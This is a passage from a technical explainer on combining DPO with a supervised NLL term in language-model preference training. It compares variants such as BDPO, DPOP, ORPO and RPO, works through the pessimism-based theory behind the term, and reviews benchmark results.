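DPO alone would fix the ratio of answer 1's probability to answer 2's at about 22,000 to 1 and leave answer 3's probability undetermined. A small alpha determines answer 3's probability and keeps most of DPO's preference for answer 1. With alpha at 1, the policy nearly reproduces how often annotators chose each answer. The supervised term also drives answer 3's probability to zero, even though the reference model gave it 10% and no annotator rejected it. A language model would not reach these exact minima, because changing one answer's probability changes others.

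### Whether the term turns training into imitation

*Rethinking DPO* argues that a coefficient large enough to correct DPO fully makes the supervised term dominate, which moves the policy away from the reference model and may cause overfitting. According to the paper, the common settings of 0.1 for beta and 1 for alpha make the supervised part of the gradient on the chosen response at least ten times as large as DPO's part. This is correct for the summed form, because the DPO weight cannot exceed beta. In the per-token form, which Pang and colleagues used with the same settings, the supervised part starts out smaller than DPO's part for any response longer than 20 tokens.

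The paper also maps the loss for a single pair whose chosen response has a reference probability of 0.4 and whose rejected response has 0.1. When alpha, the coefficient on the supervised term, is 0.01 or 0.1, the map looks much like DPO's. At 1 it has the intended shape, and at 10 the supervised term dominates.

Whether the supervised term pulls the policy away from the reference model depends on how the developer trained that model. If fine-tuning has already made the chosen responses as probable as possible on average, the supervised term is smallest when the policy equals the reference model, so it pulls the policy back towards it. The paper's main experiments approximate this condition because they began with fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Repeated training on a small dataset can still make the policy memorise particular answers.

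*Rethinking DPO* shows such memorisation in an extreme run, which trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B for 100 passes through 1% of UltraFeedback at 50 times the Hugging Face trainer's default learning rate. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, while under the combined loss the chosen responses approached a probability of 100% and the rejected ones approached zero. The model trained with the combined loss wrote a long string of meaningless fractions when asked to solve X² + 3 = 12. The model trained with plain DPO also failed, by repeating the equation. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 372, against 347 for the combined loss. The supervised term therefore did not keep the policy close to the reference model, but it didn't move it further away than DPO did.

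### Bounding the rejected response

The paper's alternative is Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which limits how much the loss can gain from a fall in the rejected response. It replaces the policy's probability of that response with a mixture:

π_mix = λ × π(rejected | x) + (1 − λ) × π_ref(rejected | x)

With λ at 0.5, the mixture cannot drop below half the reference probability, so the rejected response can add at most 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, to the margin when beta is 0.1. Any further increase in the margin has to come from the chosen response. The displaced policy from the previous section gave the chosen and rejected responses log-probabilities of −60 and −90. Its DPO loss was only 0.065, but its BDPO loss is 1.65, well above the starting value of 0.693.

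The paper proves that, for a dataset with a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ times its reference probability, provided the loss falls at every step. This guarantee does not apply to each pair in a large dataset, because the average loss can fall while some pairs get worse. BDPO can still lead the model to imitate the chosen response, since with one pair its optimum gives that response a probability of 1, as the optimum of the combined loss does. To reach a margin of 3 in the worked pair, the chosen response's log-probability would have to rise from −45 under the reference model to about −16.

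The main experiments used more ordinary training, with up to three passes through UltraFeedback or one through UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset. IFEval tests whether a model follows 541 instructions that software can check, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. The scores are percentages:

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
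| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO scored highest each time, but the differences are small and each configuration was run only once. For the smaller model, sampling error alone is about 1.7 points in the share of prompts whose instructions it follows. The paper tested several values of BDPO's λ on these same two benchmarks but kept alpha fixed at 1 for the combined loss. It doesn't specify whether the supervised term in these runs was summed or averaged.

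The scores give little sign that training with the combined loss had become mere imitation of the chosen responses. Supervised fine-tuning on those responses alone gave the smaller model 23.03 on IFEval, lower than either DPO or the combined loss. The memorisation in the 100-pass run is a reason to limit training, but it is weaker evidence about normal runs.

### The term as a constraint

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, interpret the supervised term as a constraint. Suppose a developer wants the lowest DPO loss among policies that keep the chosen responses sufficiently probable:

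minimise the DPO loss, subject to: average of log π(chosen | x) ≥ c

A Lagrange multiplier turns the constraint into a price for violating it. With alpha as the multiplier, the quantity to minimise becomes

DPO loss + alpha × ( c − average of log π(chosen | x) )

Dropping the constant c, which has no effect on the gradient, leaves the combined loss. On this reading, the DPO loss widens the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, while the supervised term keeps the probability of the chosen response from falling.

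A policy that minimises the combined loss has the lowest DPO loss among all policies with at least the same average log-probability for the chosen responses. The equivalence is looser in practice because the developer sets the weight alpha and learns only afterwards which limit c it corresponds to. In the three-answer example with disagreement, alphas of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 correspond to limits of −2.33, −0.71 and −0.58, and no policy can exceed −0.58. A true constraint also has no effect once the policy is above the limit, whereas a fixed alpha continues to favour higher log-probabilities for the chosen responses.

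A developer can instead adjust the multiplier during training. *Mining the Explainability and Generalization* (2024), a study of fact verification, learns two multipliers. One is for a constraint that requires the chosen response to gain a set amount of probability, and the other is for a constraint on the rejected response.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues needed the supervised term when they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to pick random integers from a given interval. Without it, the model tended to produce numbers outside the interval. Their method compares groups of responses, and the preferred groups had numbers spread evenly over the interval. Widening the margin between groups does not determine how much probability goes to other numbers, as with answer 3 in the three-answer example. They used an alpha of 0.001 with their version of DPO and 0.1 with their version of IPO. The DPO value is a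 thousandth of Pang and colleagues' value, but the two are hard to compare because each response was a single number and beta was 0.01.

### Penalties and anchors

Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO does not replace the supervised term, because it stops raising their probability once preference training begins. Pang and colleagues tried DPO from the original chat model and from a copy fine-tuned on the chosen solutions. The chosen solutions lost probability in both cases, and lost more when DPO started from the fine-tuned copy. With the supervised term added to the loss, they gained probability from either starting point.

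For DPOP, the method from *Smaug* that penalises a chosen response only when it falls below its reference probability, *Rethinking DPO* gives the loss as

−log σ( margin − λ × max(0, −implicit reward of the chosen response) )

The worked pair has a chosen implicit reward of 0.3, so the penalty is zero and DPOP is identical to DPO. The displaced policy has a chosen reward of −1.5. With λ at 5, the value used in *Smaug*, the penalty lowers the margin from 2.7 to −4.8 and the loss rises to 4.81. Because the penalty is inside σ, a further fall in the rejected response's probability can still offset it. *Rethinking DPO* points out that DPOP therefore keeps DPO's stray solutions. In a toy test with four prompts, DPOP stopped the chosen response's probability from falling but, unlike the combined loss, failed to suppress some answers that were missing from the pairs.

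An anchored loss compares the chosen response's implicit reward with a fixed value. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, add this term for models that answer questions about images:

−log σ( implicit reward of the chosen response − δ )

MDPO sets δ to zero by default and argues that lowering the probability of chosen responses can do harm because those responses are often good. Unlike the supervised term, the anchor depends on the reference model, and it weakens as the chosen response's probability rises above its probability under that model. MDPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on a hallucination benchmark from 2.28 with DPO to 2.96, on a scale from zero to six. It also adds a loss that compares the original image with a cropped one, so the gain cannot be attributed to the anchor alone.

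The table compares the weights on the two responses in the worked pair and under the displaced policy. It uses β = 0.1, α = 1 with per-token NLL, λ = 5 for DPOP and 0.5 for BDPO, and δ = 0.

| Loss | Worked pair: chosen | Worked pair: rejected | Displaced: chosen | Displaced: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| DPO+NLL | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.006 |
| DPOP | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.595 | 0.099 |
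| DPO with anchor | 0.080 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.006 |
| BDPO | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.081 | almost 0 |

DPO now has almost no effect on the displaced pair because the pair's margin is already wide. All four alternatives still push the chosen response's probability back up. DPOP has the strongest effect. The combined loss pushes less than it did in the worked pair because its supervised weight does not depend on whether the response has lost probability.

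*C2-DPO* (2025) penalises the two implicit rewards when both are large in magnitude and have the same sign. The penalty therefore applies to the displaced policy, whose implicit rewards are −1.5 and −4.2. Unlike the supervised term, it also discourages a large rise in both rewards.

### Losses without a reference model

CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) combines a supervised term with a preference loss that omits the reference model. The preference loss is

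−log σ( beta × log π(chosen | x) − beta × log π(rejected | x) )

In the worked pair, the difference inside σ is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for DPO. Training doesn't require a second model in memory, but the preference loss no longer measures the policy's change from a starting point.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) takes the NLL of the chosen response as its main loss and adds a weighted preference loss based on odds. It averages each response's log-probability over its tokens and exponentiates the average to get a probability p. The odds are p / (1 − p), and the preference loss is −log σ(log(chosen odds / rejected odds)). If the rejected response in the worked pair has 40 tokens, p is 0.25 for the chosen response and 0.29 for the rejected one. ORPO would therefore treat the pair as wrongly ordered, unlike CPO and DPO.

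CPO and ORPO also have a supervised term, but its role differs from that in the combined loss. CPO and ORPO rely on supervised training to keep the policy near good text, whereas the combined loss, which adds the term to DPO, still measures log-ratios against the reference model. In *Rethinking DPO*, ORPO scored 25.81 on IFEval with the smaller model, about the same as the combined loss.

### Names that refer to several methods

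The name RPO is ambiguous. Pang and colleagues call their procedure Iterative RPO, for reasoning preference optimisation. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* cites their paper alongside another RPO paper with a related loss. That other paper's derivation uses an adversarially chosen reward to motivate the supervised term. The training library EasyDeL expands the "rpo" in its rpo_alpha setting as "Relative Preference Optimization".

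DPOP usually means DPO-Positive, the penalty from *Smaug*. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* uses the same abbreviation for a method that penalises the answer the reference model produces when it picks the most likely token at each step, but only while the policy gives the chosen response a lower likelihood than the rejected one. The name mDPO also has two meanings. Wang, Zhao and colleagues use it for their comparisons of groups, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues use it for their work on images. A coefficient reported for one of these methods may make no sense for another with the same name.

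### Setting the loss in a training library

The current Hugging Face trainer can add several losses together. The ordinary DPO loss is called "sigmoid", and "sft" is the NLL of the preferred response. A developer would set the combined loss like this:

```
alpha = 1.0
training_args = DPOConfig(
    beta=0.1,
    loss_type=["sigmoid", "sft"],
    loss_weights=[1.0, alpha],
)
```

Hugging Face's example combines three losses, following mixed preference optimisation (MPO), a recipe for models that take images as well as text. It gives DPO a weight of 0.8, the supervised loss a weight of 1.0, and a classifier that judges each response separately a weight of 0.2. The supervised coefficient is therefore 1.25 relative to DPO. The trainer accepts only one loss type with the Liger kernel, a memory-saving add-on, so developers cannot use the combined loss with it.

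Older versions of the trainer used the single setting rpo_alpha instead. Swift, another training library, offers both this setting and a list of weighted losses, and describes the added supervised loss as a way to make training more stable. It also recommends fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO, so a developer who does both trains on them twice. For losses the trainer doesn't include, Hugging Face suggests subclassing it and replacing the method that computes the loss. The library didn't include DPOP when *Rethinking DPO* ran its experiments, so the paper used a separate implementation.

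The first logged loss shows whether the software sums the NLL over tokens or averages it per token. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the DPO part of the loss is 0.693, so subtracting 0.693 and dividing by alpha gives the NLL. In the worked pair, where the starting log-probability is −45 over 30 tokens, the result would be 45 for the summed form and 1.5 for the per-token form.

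## The argument that the supervised term limits overoptimisation

A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is often harmless, so a developer who adds the supervised term needs a reason to keep them probable. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give one in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. They derive the combined loss from a worst-case treatment of the reward and prove that, under certain assumptions, the resulting method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), limits overoptimisation.

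### Pessimism

A fixed set of preference pairs leaves some rewards poorly determined. A policy that maximises the estimated reward will favour responses whose reward is overestimated, and large errors are most likely where data are scarce. Pessimism means judging each option by the lowest value that the data reasonably allow.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the rule with a choice among a few actions. Suppose action A has averaged a reward of 0.70 over 1,000 trials, with a margin of error of 0.03, and action B has averaged 0.80 over four trials, with a margin of 0.50. The lower bounds are 0.67 for A and 0.30 for B, so a pessimist picks A.

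Picking the action with the highest average is safe only if the data cover every action well, which is called all-policy coverage. Picking the action with the highest lower bound does about as well as any action the data cover, so it needs only single-policy coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a low DPO loss guarantees a good policy only under all-policy, or global, coverage.

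Confidence intervals like those in the example are extremely difficult to construct for a neural network, as Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) note in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. Liu and colleagues avoid them by imagining an adversary who picks the reward function but is penalised when that function fits the pairs badly.

### From an adversarial reward to the combined loss

Write L(r) for the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward function r on the pairs. RPO looks for the policy π that maximises the lowest value, over all reward functions in some class, of

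η × ( average of [ r(x, y) − r(x, y_base) ] − beta × KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r)

Here y is a response from the policy and y_base is one from a fixed baseline policy. The coefficient η sets how much weight the adversary gives to lowering the policy's reward relative to fitting the pairs. If a response appears in no pair, the adversary can give it the lowest reward without worsening the fit. In the three-answer example, a policy that shifts its probability to answer 3 therefore does poorly in the worst case. The baseline is needed because the pairs determine only differences in reward. Without it, the adversary could lower every reward for a prompt by the same amount without changing L(r).

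In this problem the policy comes first and the adversary responds by choosing a reward function. Liu and colleagues reverse the order, which is not always valid. Suppose the adversary has only two reward functions to choose from, and both fit the pairs equally well. One gives response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0, and the other does the opposite. Ignoring the KL penalty, a policy that comes first does best by splitting its probability evenly between A and B, which guarantees 0.5. A policy that comes second can put all its probability on the better response and score 1, but the same policy would score 0 under the other reward function.

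The two orders give the same value if the adversary may also use the average of the two functions, which gives both responses a reward of 0.5. Every policy scores 0.5 under that average, so the KL penalty is needed to single out the even split, which it does if the reference model gives each response 50%. Liu and colleagues' proof likewise uses a minimax theorem from 1953, which requires a condition on the class of reward functions, and the KL penalty, which ensures that each reward function has only one best policy.

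Once the reward function comes first, the best policy is the reweighted reference model from the derivation of DPO, and its penalised reward is beta × log Z(x). What remains is to minimise over r

η × average of ( beta × log Z(x) − r(x, y_base) ) + L(r)

The bracket is the gain over the baseline that r promises to its own best policy. Replacing r with beta × log(π / π_ref) + beta × log Z(x) turns L(r) into the DPO loss and the bracket into −beta × log( π(y_base | x) / π_ref(y_base | x) ). Without the constant reference term, the loss is

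DPO loss + η × beta × average NLL of the baseline's responses

This is the combined loss with alpha equal to η × beta and the NLL summed over tokens.

The supervised term thus penalises reward functions that predict too large a gain over the baseline. The larger the predicted gain, the lower the probability that the best policy gives the baseline's response. In the earlier example, the reference probabilities for responses A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and beta is 1. If the baseline always gives A, the predicted gain is 1.33 − 1 = 0.33, and the best policy gives A a probability of 0.36. If the reward function overrates C at 5, the predicted gain rises to 2.50 and the probability of A drops to 0.04.

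Mei and colleagues reached the same kind of loss independently. They start from the reversed order, fitting the reward function with a penalty on the value that its best policy would obtain, so they do not need the exchange to get the loss. For training that collects new comparisons as it goes, they flip the sign of the term, which pushes the policy away from the baseline to make it explore.

### Why the chosen responses can serve as the baseline

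The theory allows any baseline that the data cover. Liu and colleagues suggest using the chosen responses, which are in the data by construction. The term then becomes the ordinary NLL of the chosen response. If the baseline were the initial model's own responses, the term would pull the policy back towards its starting point.

The proof compares the target policy's responses with the baseline's, so if both tend to resemble chosen responses, the data must contain pairs in which both responses resemble chosen ones. Liu and colleagues argue that it does, as long as the two responses in a pair are close enough in quality that either could be preferred. The remaining requirement is that the chosen responses cover the policy the developer hopes to match. The argument is weaker for a dataset that pairs good answers with obviously bad ones.

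### The guarantee

Let J be a policy's average true reward, N the number of pairs, π̂ the trained policy and π any target policy that the data cover. Rewards lie between 0 and R. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [ √6 × (1 + e^R)² × (C² + 1) × ι + 4 × KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] / (4√N)

The quantity ι is the square root of log(M / δ), where M is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the class closely. Halving the bound takes about four times as many pairs because of the √N.

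The coverage coefficient C is based on two errors of each reward function in the class: its average error in comparing the target policy's responses with the baseline's, and its root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data. C is the largest ratio of the first error to the second. Suppose the target always gives response X, the baseline always gives Y, and 1% of the pairs compare the two. A reward function that is wrong by 1 on this comparison and right on all others has a ratio of 1 / √0.01 = 10, which contributes 100 to the bound through C². If no pair in the data includes X or Y, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

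With R at 5, the factor (1 + e^R)² is about 22,000. Even with C and ι both at 1 and no KL term, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 would take about 750 million pairs. The number is this large partly because the proof uses a loose lower bound, 1 / (1 + e^R)², for the slope of the logistic function between −R and R. The true minimum is e^R / (1 + e^R)², which reduces the factor to about 150 and the requirement to about 34,000 pairs, although a realistic ι would raise the requirement again.

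Some exponential dependence on R is probably unavoidable. Annotators prefer the better response 99.3% of the time when the rewards differ by 5 and 99.8% when they differ by 6, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two cases apart. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) cites a conjecture that no method limited to a fixed dataset can avoid this dependence. The paper also works out Liu and colleagues' bound for a finite list of prompts and responses, and finds that the number of pairs needed grows with e^(4R) and the fourth power of the coverage coefficient, so doubling the coefficient would require 16 times as many pairs.

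### Which premises hold for a language model

The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of reward functions it considers. Preferences must therefore follow Bradley-Terry and, for the combined loss, the policy's log-ratios must be able to express the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter example shows what can happen when the log-ratios cannot express it. The proof also assumes that rewards stay between 0 and R, but the loss does not limit the implicit reward. In the forum thread about training logs, the average margin was 50, which would put R at 50 or more and make the bound meaningless.

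Exchanging the maximum and minimum requires the class of reward functions to be "convex-like". For any two reward functions in the class and any weighting, the class must contain a third whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of the first two objectives, whatever the policy. Linear reward models meet this condition because the class contains every weighted average of its members. In DPO, averaging two implicit rewards means taking the weighted geometric mean of two policies and rescaling it so that the probabilities sum to one. There is no reason to expect that a network of fixed size can represent the resulting policy, even if it can represent the original two.

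If the condition fails, the guarantee still holds for the original worst-case problem, which nobody can solve directly for a language model. It no longer applies to the combined loss, and minimising that loss may produce a policy like the one in the example with two reward functions, which puts all its probability on one response.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, object mainly to the convexity condition, which they call unrealistic for language models. They report a proof that, without it, DPO with a supervised term has no single-policy guarantee, and they conclude that the term is "insufficient to mitigate overoptimization". Their result does not directly cover the usual recipe, because the supervised term they analyse averages over the reference model's responses instead of the chosen ones. But Liu and colleagues' proof needs the convexity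 condition in both cases. Even without a worst-case guarantee, the term may still limit overoptimisation on a particular model and dataset.

We usually don't know whether the data cover a good policy, because C depends on the true reward. C is at most the largest ratio between how often the target and baseline produce a pair of responses and how often that pair occurs in the data. This ratio can become enormous for long responses. If each of a response's 300 tokens is 10% more likely under the target policy than in the data, the whole response is 2.6 trillion times more likely. C can be far smaller than this limit if what the model learns from one response carries over to similar ones, but nobody has measured this.

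An extension of the theorem to new prompts multiplies the bound by the largest ratio of a prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in training. This assumes that the ratio has a limit. Liu and colleagues support the assumption by plotting prompt embeddings in two of their 1,536 dimensions. Such a plot can reveal a gross mismatch, but it cannot establish a limit on the ratio.

The theorem also prescribes the coefficients:

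beta = 1 / √N

η = √24 × ι / ( (1 + e^R)² × √N )

Alpha, their product, should therefore fall roughly in proportion to 1/N. More data leave less uncertainty, so less pessimism is needed. A recipe that keeps alpha at 1 for every dataset does not make this adjustment. In the three-answer example with disagreement, an alpha of 1 made the policy nearly copy the annotators' choice frequencies, and it would do so even with unlimited data.

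*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) shows a similar effect with a different pessimistic variant of DPO. In synthetic tests with known rewards, the policy's shortfall shrank as the data grew, then levelled off above zero. The paper attributes the remaining shortfall to a lasting bias from pessimism.

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues chose an η of 0.005 based on performance on held-out data. They used it both for a model trained on about 60,000 pairs and for one trained on about 7,000, although the schedule would make η nearly three times as large for the smaller set. They set beta to 0.01 and 0.05, where the schedule gives 0.004 and 0.012. It is impossible to tell whether 0.005 is close to the prescribed η without knowing R and ι. With 60,000 pairs and an ι of 10, the formula gives 0.0145 if R is 1 and 0.000009 if R is 5.

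Many recipes also average the NLL per token, as Liu and colleagues did in further tests on mathematics, reasoning and coding, with a coefficient of 0.2. In the theory, this amounts to a baseline that favours short chosen responses and an η that varies from prompt to prompt, but the theorem does not allow η to vary.

### Gradient size and direction

Liu and colleagues also give a more intuitive reason for the supervised term, which is that it changes the direction of DPO's gradient, while beta changes only its size. This is right for a single pair, because the supervised term adds the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability alone, and no value of beta can do that.

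Training averages over many pairs, however, and beta changes their relative weights. Suppose the log-ratio of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by 20 in one pair and falls short by 20 in another. The second, misranked pair has 1.2 times the weight of the first when beta is 0.01, and 7.4 times when beta is 0.1. If the two pairs' gradients are equally long before weighting and at right angles, raising beta from 0.01 to 0.1 turns the combined gradient by about 32 degrees. Beta leaves the direction of the batch gradient unchanged only at the first step, when every margin is zero.

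In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the chosen responses had a notably higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO, which they take as a sign of less overoptimisation. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the supervised term directly raises that log-probability and its fall under DPO has other possible causes. RPO also scored higher than DPO on most of their benchmarks, but that doesn't show that pessimism was the reason.

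### Other ways to build in pessimism

Huang and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to the KL penalty, which they consider too weak to keep the policy near responses that the data cover. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared divergence to this penalty, which changes the implicit reward from beta × log t to beta × (t + log t), where t is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Suppose one response has a ratio of 1 and another should have a reward 10 × beta higher. DPO raises the second response's ratio to about 22,000, while χPO raises it to about 9. Huang and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for χPO without the convexity condition, but they assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the data.

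Barla and colleagues object that this assumption often fails. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a range of models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available. They also apply the objection to the combined loss, because its guarantee needs a baseline that the data cover. The objection is weaker there, since the supervised term needs only sample responses from the baseline, which the chosen responses provide. However, the theorem treats the average over the baseline as exact, while training estimates it from the same finite set of pairs.

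Their own method, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the data. It then samples each response roughly in proportion to the lowest probability any policy gives it, which favours responses the policies agree on. If three policies give a response probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.01, PEPO uses 0.01. Its guarantee requires only single-policy coverage and no knowledge of who wrote the responses, but it applies only to finite lists of prompts and responses. The number of pairs needed to guarantee a given gap grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so for long texts it is too large to be of practical use.

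On AlpacaEval 2, PEPO beat the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral, compared with 69.7% and 72.4% for DPO with the supervised term. Each figure is the method's best result over several epochs. PEPO has to run several policies to write each answer. Barla and colleagues say it is an open problem to find a DPO-like method that works for general policies and needs neither convexity nor knowledge of the data's source.

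## What experiments show about adding the supervised term

The pessimism argument suggests that the supervised term should help, but its proof assumes conditions that a language model is unlikely to meet. Experiments that train the same model with and without the term are better evidence. In a 2024 experiment, the term produced large gains in mathematics. In tests on general chat data in 2024 and 2026, the gains were small enough that most of them could be due to chance.

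### Mathematics and science questions

Pang and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B Chat, a 2023 model. Its scores are now dated, but the comparison between losses is still informative.

For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. The researchers sorted these by final answer, without checking the reasoning. Solutions with the right answer could become chosen responses, and those with a wrong answer could become rejected ones. The researchers added the dataset's human-written solutions so that every problem had at least one correct solution. Ten pairs per problem gave them 55,000 to 60,000 pairs after filtering. They then trained on the combined loss, with alpha set to 1 and beta to 0.1.

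They did much the same with ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Supervised, on chosen solutions only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
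| Supervised, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO+NLL, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO+NLL, final round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

After one round, the combined loss beat DPO by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH, far more than sampling error would produce. On ARC-Challenge it led by only 2.0 points. With 1,172 test questions, that is about 1.3 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, so the lead could be due to chance.

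On MATH, supervised training alone reached 16.8%, and the combined loss added only 0.9 points. DPO alone did not improve the model. Nearly all the improvement on MATH could therefore have come from imitating correct solutions. On GSM8K, neither loss alone came close to the combined result.

The benefit of the supervised term was close to what supervised training achieved by itself:

| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
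|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, gain over starting model | 9.6 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| DPO+NLL, gain over DPO | 11.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

This suggests that the term does more than stop DPO from making the chosen solutions less likely. The model also learns from these solutions, beyond what it learns through DPO. Some of what it learns may be formatting. The scoring software expects the final answer in a set format, so it can mark a well-reasoned solution wrong if the format differs. Chosen solutions sampled from the model always have an answer the software can read, and the supervised term trains the model to produce one. The experiments do not separate better formatting from better reasoning.

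Supervised training before DPO did not have the same effect as adding the supervised term to the loss. On MATH, supervised training raised the score from 12.5% to 16.8%, and DPO then lowered it to 10.5%. On GSM8K, DPO also lowered the score by about five points. With the combined loss, the model reached 73.1% on GSM8K whether or not it had supervised training first.

Pang and colleagues suggest that the term works by preventing the chosen solutions' probability from falling. This fits the results on GSM8K, where that probability fell under DPO and rose under the combined loss. It fits MATH less well, because the chosen solutions became slightly more probable even under DPO, yet the model trained with the combined loss still scored 5.3 points higher. Likelihood displacement may still have contributed, since an average can hide falls for individual solutions, but learning from correct solutions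 is a simpler explanation.

### What the controls leave open

The often-quoted 81.6% on GSM8K comes from four rounds of training. In each round, the latest model wrote new solutions to the same problems, and the researchers trained it on new pairs. The score was 73.1% after the first round, then 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. A single round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%, so repeating the procedure helped more than enlarging the dataset. Pang and colleagues report plain DPO for the first round only, where it scored 11.3 points lower than training with the supervised term. That difference is the fair measure of the term's effect, since nobody knows what plain DPO would have scored after four rounds.

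The researchers chose alpha, the weight on the supervised term, from four values during the first GSM8K round and kept it for all the other experiments. This makes the MATH and ARC-Challenge results more convincing, because alpha was not fitted to those tasks. However, they do not report results for the other three values or a search for the best beta for plain DPO. Some of the 11.3-point gain over plain DPO might disappear if DPO were better tuned.

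On ARC-Challenge, guessing among four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time, so some chosen solutions must have reached it through bad reasoning. The supervised term trains the model to imitate these too. Accuracy still rose from 77.8% to 84.8% in the first round, which suggests that the method tolerates a fair amount of noise.

Pang and colleagues doubt that their result applies to every dataset. In their experiments, almost all the solutions came from the model being trained, so both responses in a pair were already reasonably probable. They say it is unclear whether the supervised term is necessary when the pairs come from other models. They also don't know how their method would perform on general instructions that have no single best answer. Chat datasets such as UltraFeedback differ from their data in both ways.

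### Chat data in 2024

In addition to their theory, Liu and colleagues tested the term on chat data. They followed the training set-ups of two released chat models, Zephyr 7B Beta and Zephyr 7B Gemma, both trained with plain DPO. The first run started from a fine-tuned Mistral 7B and used UltraFeedback. The second started from a fine-tuned Gemma 7B and used a mixture of public preference datasets with about 7,000 pairs. The settings for DPO and the combined loss were the same apart from the supervised term.

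MT-Bench has GPT-4 score answers to 160 questions from 1 to 10. The other figures are percentages:

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DPO+NLL | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, DPO+NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.2 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 17.3 | 21.0 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| Direct comparison on held-out prompts | 44.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 |

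The combined loss came out ahead every time, but mostly by very little. For the direct comparison, GPT-4 judged answers to 200 prompts from each dataset's test set, and the researchers kept 150 usable verdicts. If the two Mistral models were equally good and there were no ties, a split at least as uneven as 56% to 44% would occur about one time in six. Pooling the two comparisons gives 55% over 300 prompts, and a result at least that uneven would occur about one time in eleven. Ties would make these results somewhat less likely to arise by chance, but the evidence would still be suggestive at best.

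The gain of 2.1 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval also looks small beside the eight-point gap between two DPO models in the same experiment. The released Zephyr 7B Beta scored 13.2% and Liu and colleagues' own DPO version scored 21.2%, although both had the same starting point, used the same preference dataset and had no supervised term. Liu and colleagues' configurations each list a single random seed, so it is hard to know how much the result would vary between runs.

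They also tested the Gemma model on mathematics, science questions and programming, using the per-token version of the combined loss:

| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO | DPO+NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| ARC, easy questions | 75.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (Python problems) | 50.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| MBPP Plus | 44.2 | 43.9 | 46.3 |

The gains on GSM8K and the easy science questions are more impressive than those on chat. They are also harder to explain with Pang and colleagues' account, because the model was not trained on its own solutions to these problems. But two of the five benchmarks showed no gain, and MBPP Plus has only a few hundred problems. The released Zephyr 7B Gemma, trained with plain DPO, scored 47.3% on GSM8K, about halfway between the two runs' scores.

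### How strong Liu and colleagues' term was

The strength of the supervised term, alpha, is uncertain in the chat experiments. The paper's formula for alpha is η × beta, with η at 0.005 for both models. The appendix lists 0.01 and 0.05 as "eta", but these are most likely the values of beta, since the list is meant to give the settings other than η.

With those values, the formula gives an alpha of 0.00005 for Mistral and 0.00025 for Gemma, applied to the summed NLL. In both cases, the supervised weight on the chosen response would start at 1% of the DPO weight. If the code instead multiplied the NLL by η directly, the supervised weight would start equal to the DPO weight for Mistral and at 20% of it for Gemma.

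A term that starts at 1% of the DPO weight seems too weak to have made the chosen responses notably more probable than under DPO, although its share grows as the margins widen. The experiments may therefore have used the stronger version, but the paper doesn't make this clear. Anyone copying the value 0.005 should first check which formula their software uses.

### A coefficient sweep in 2026

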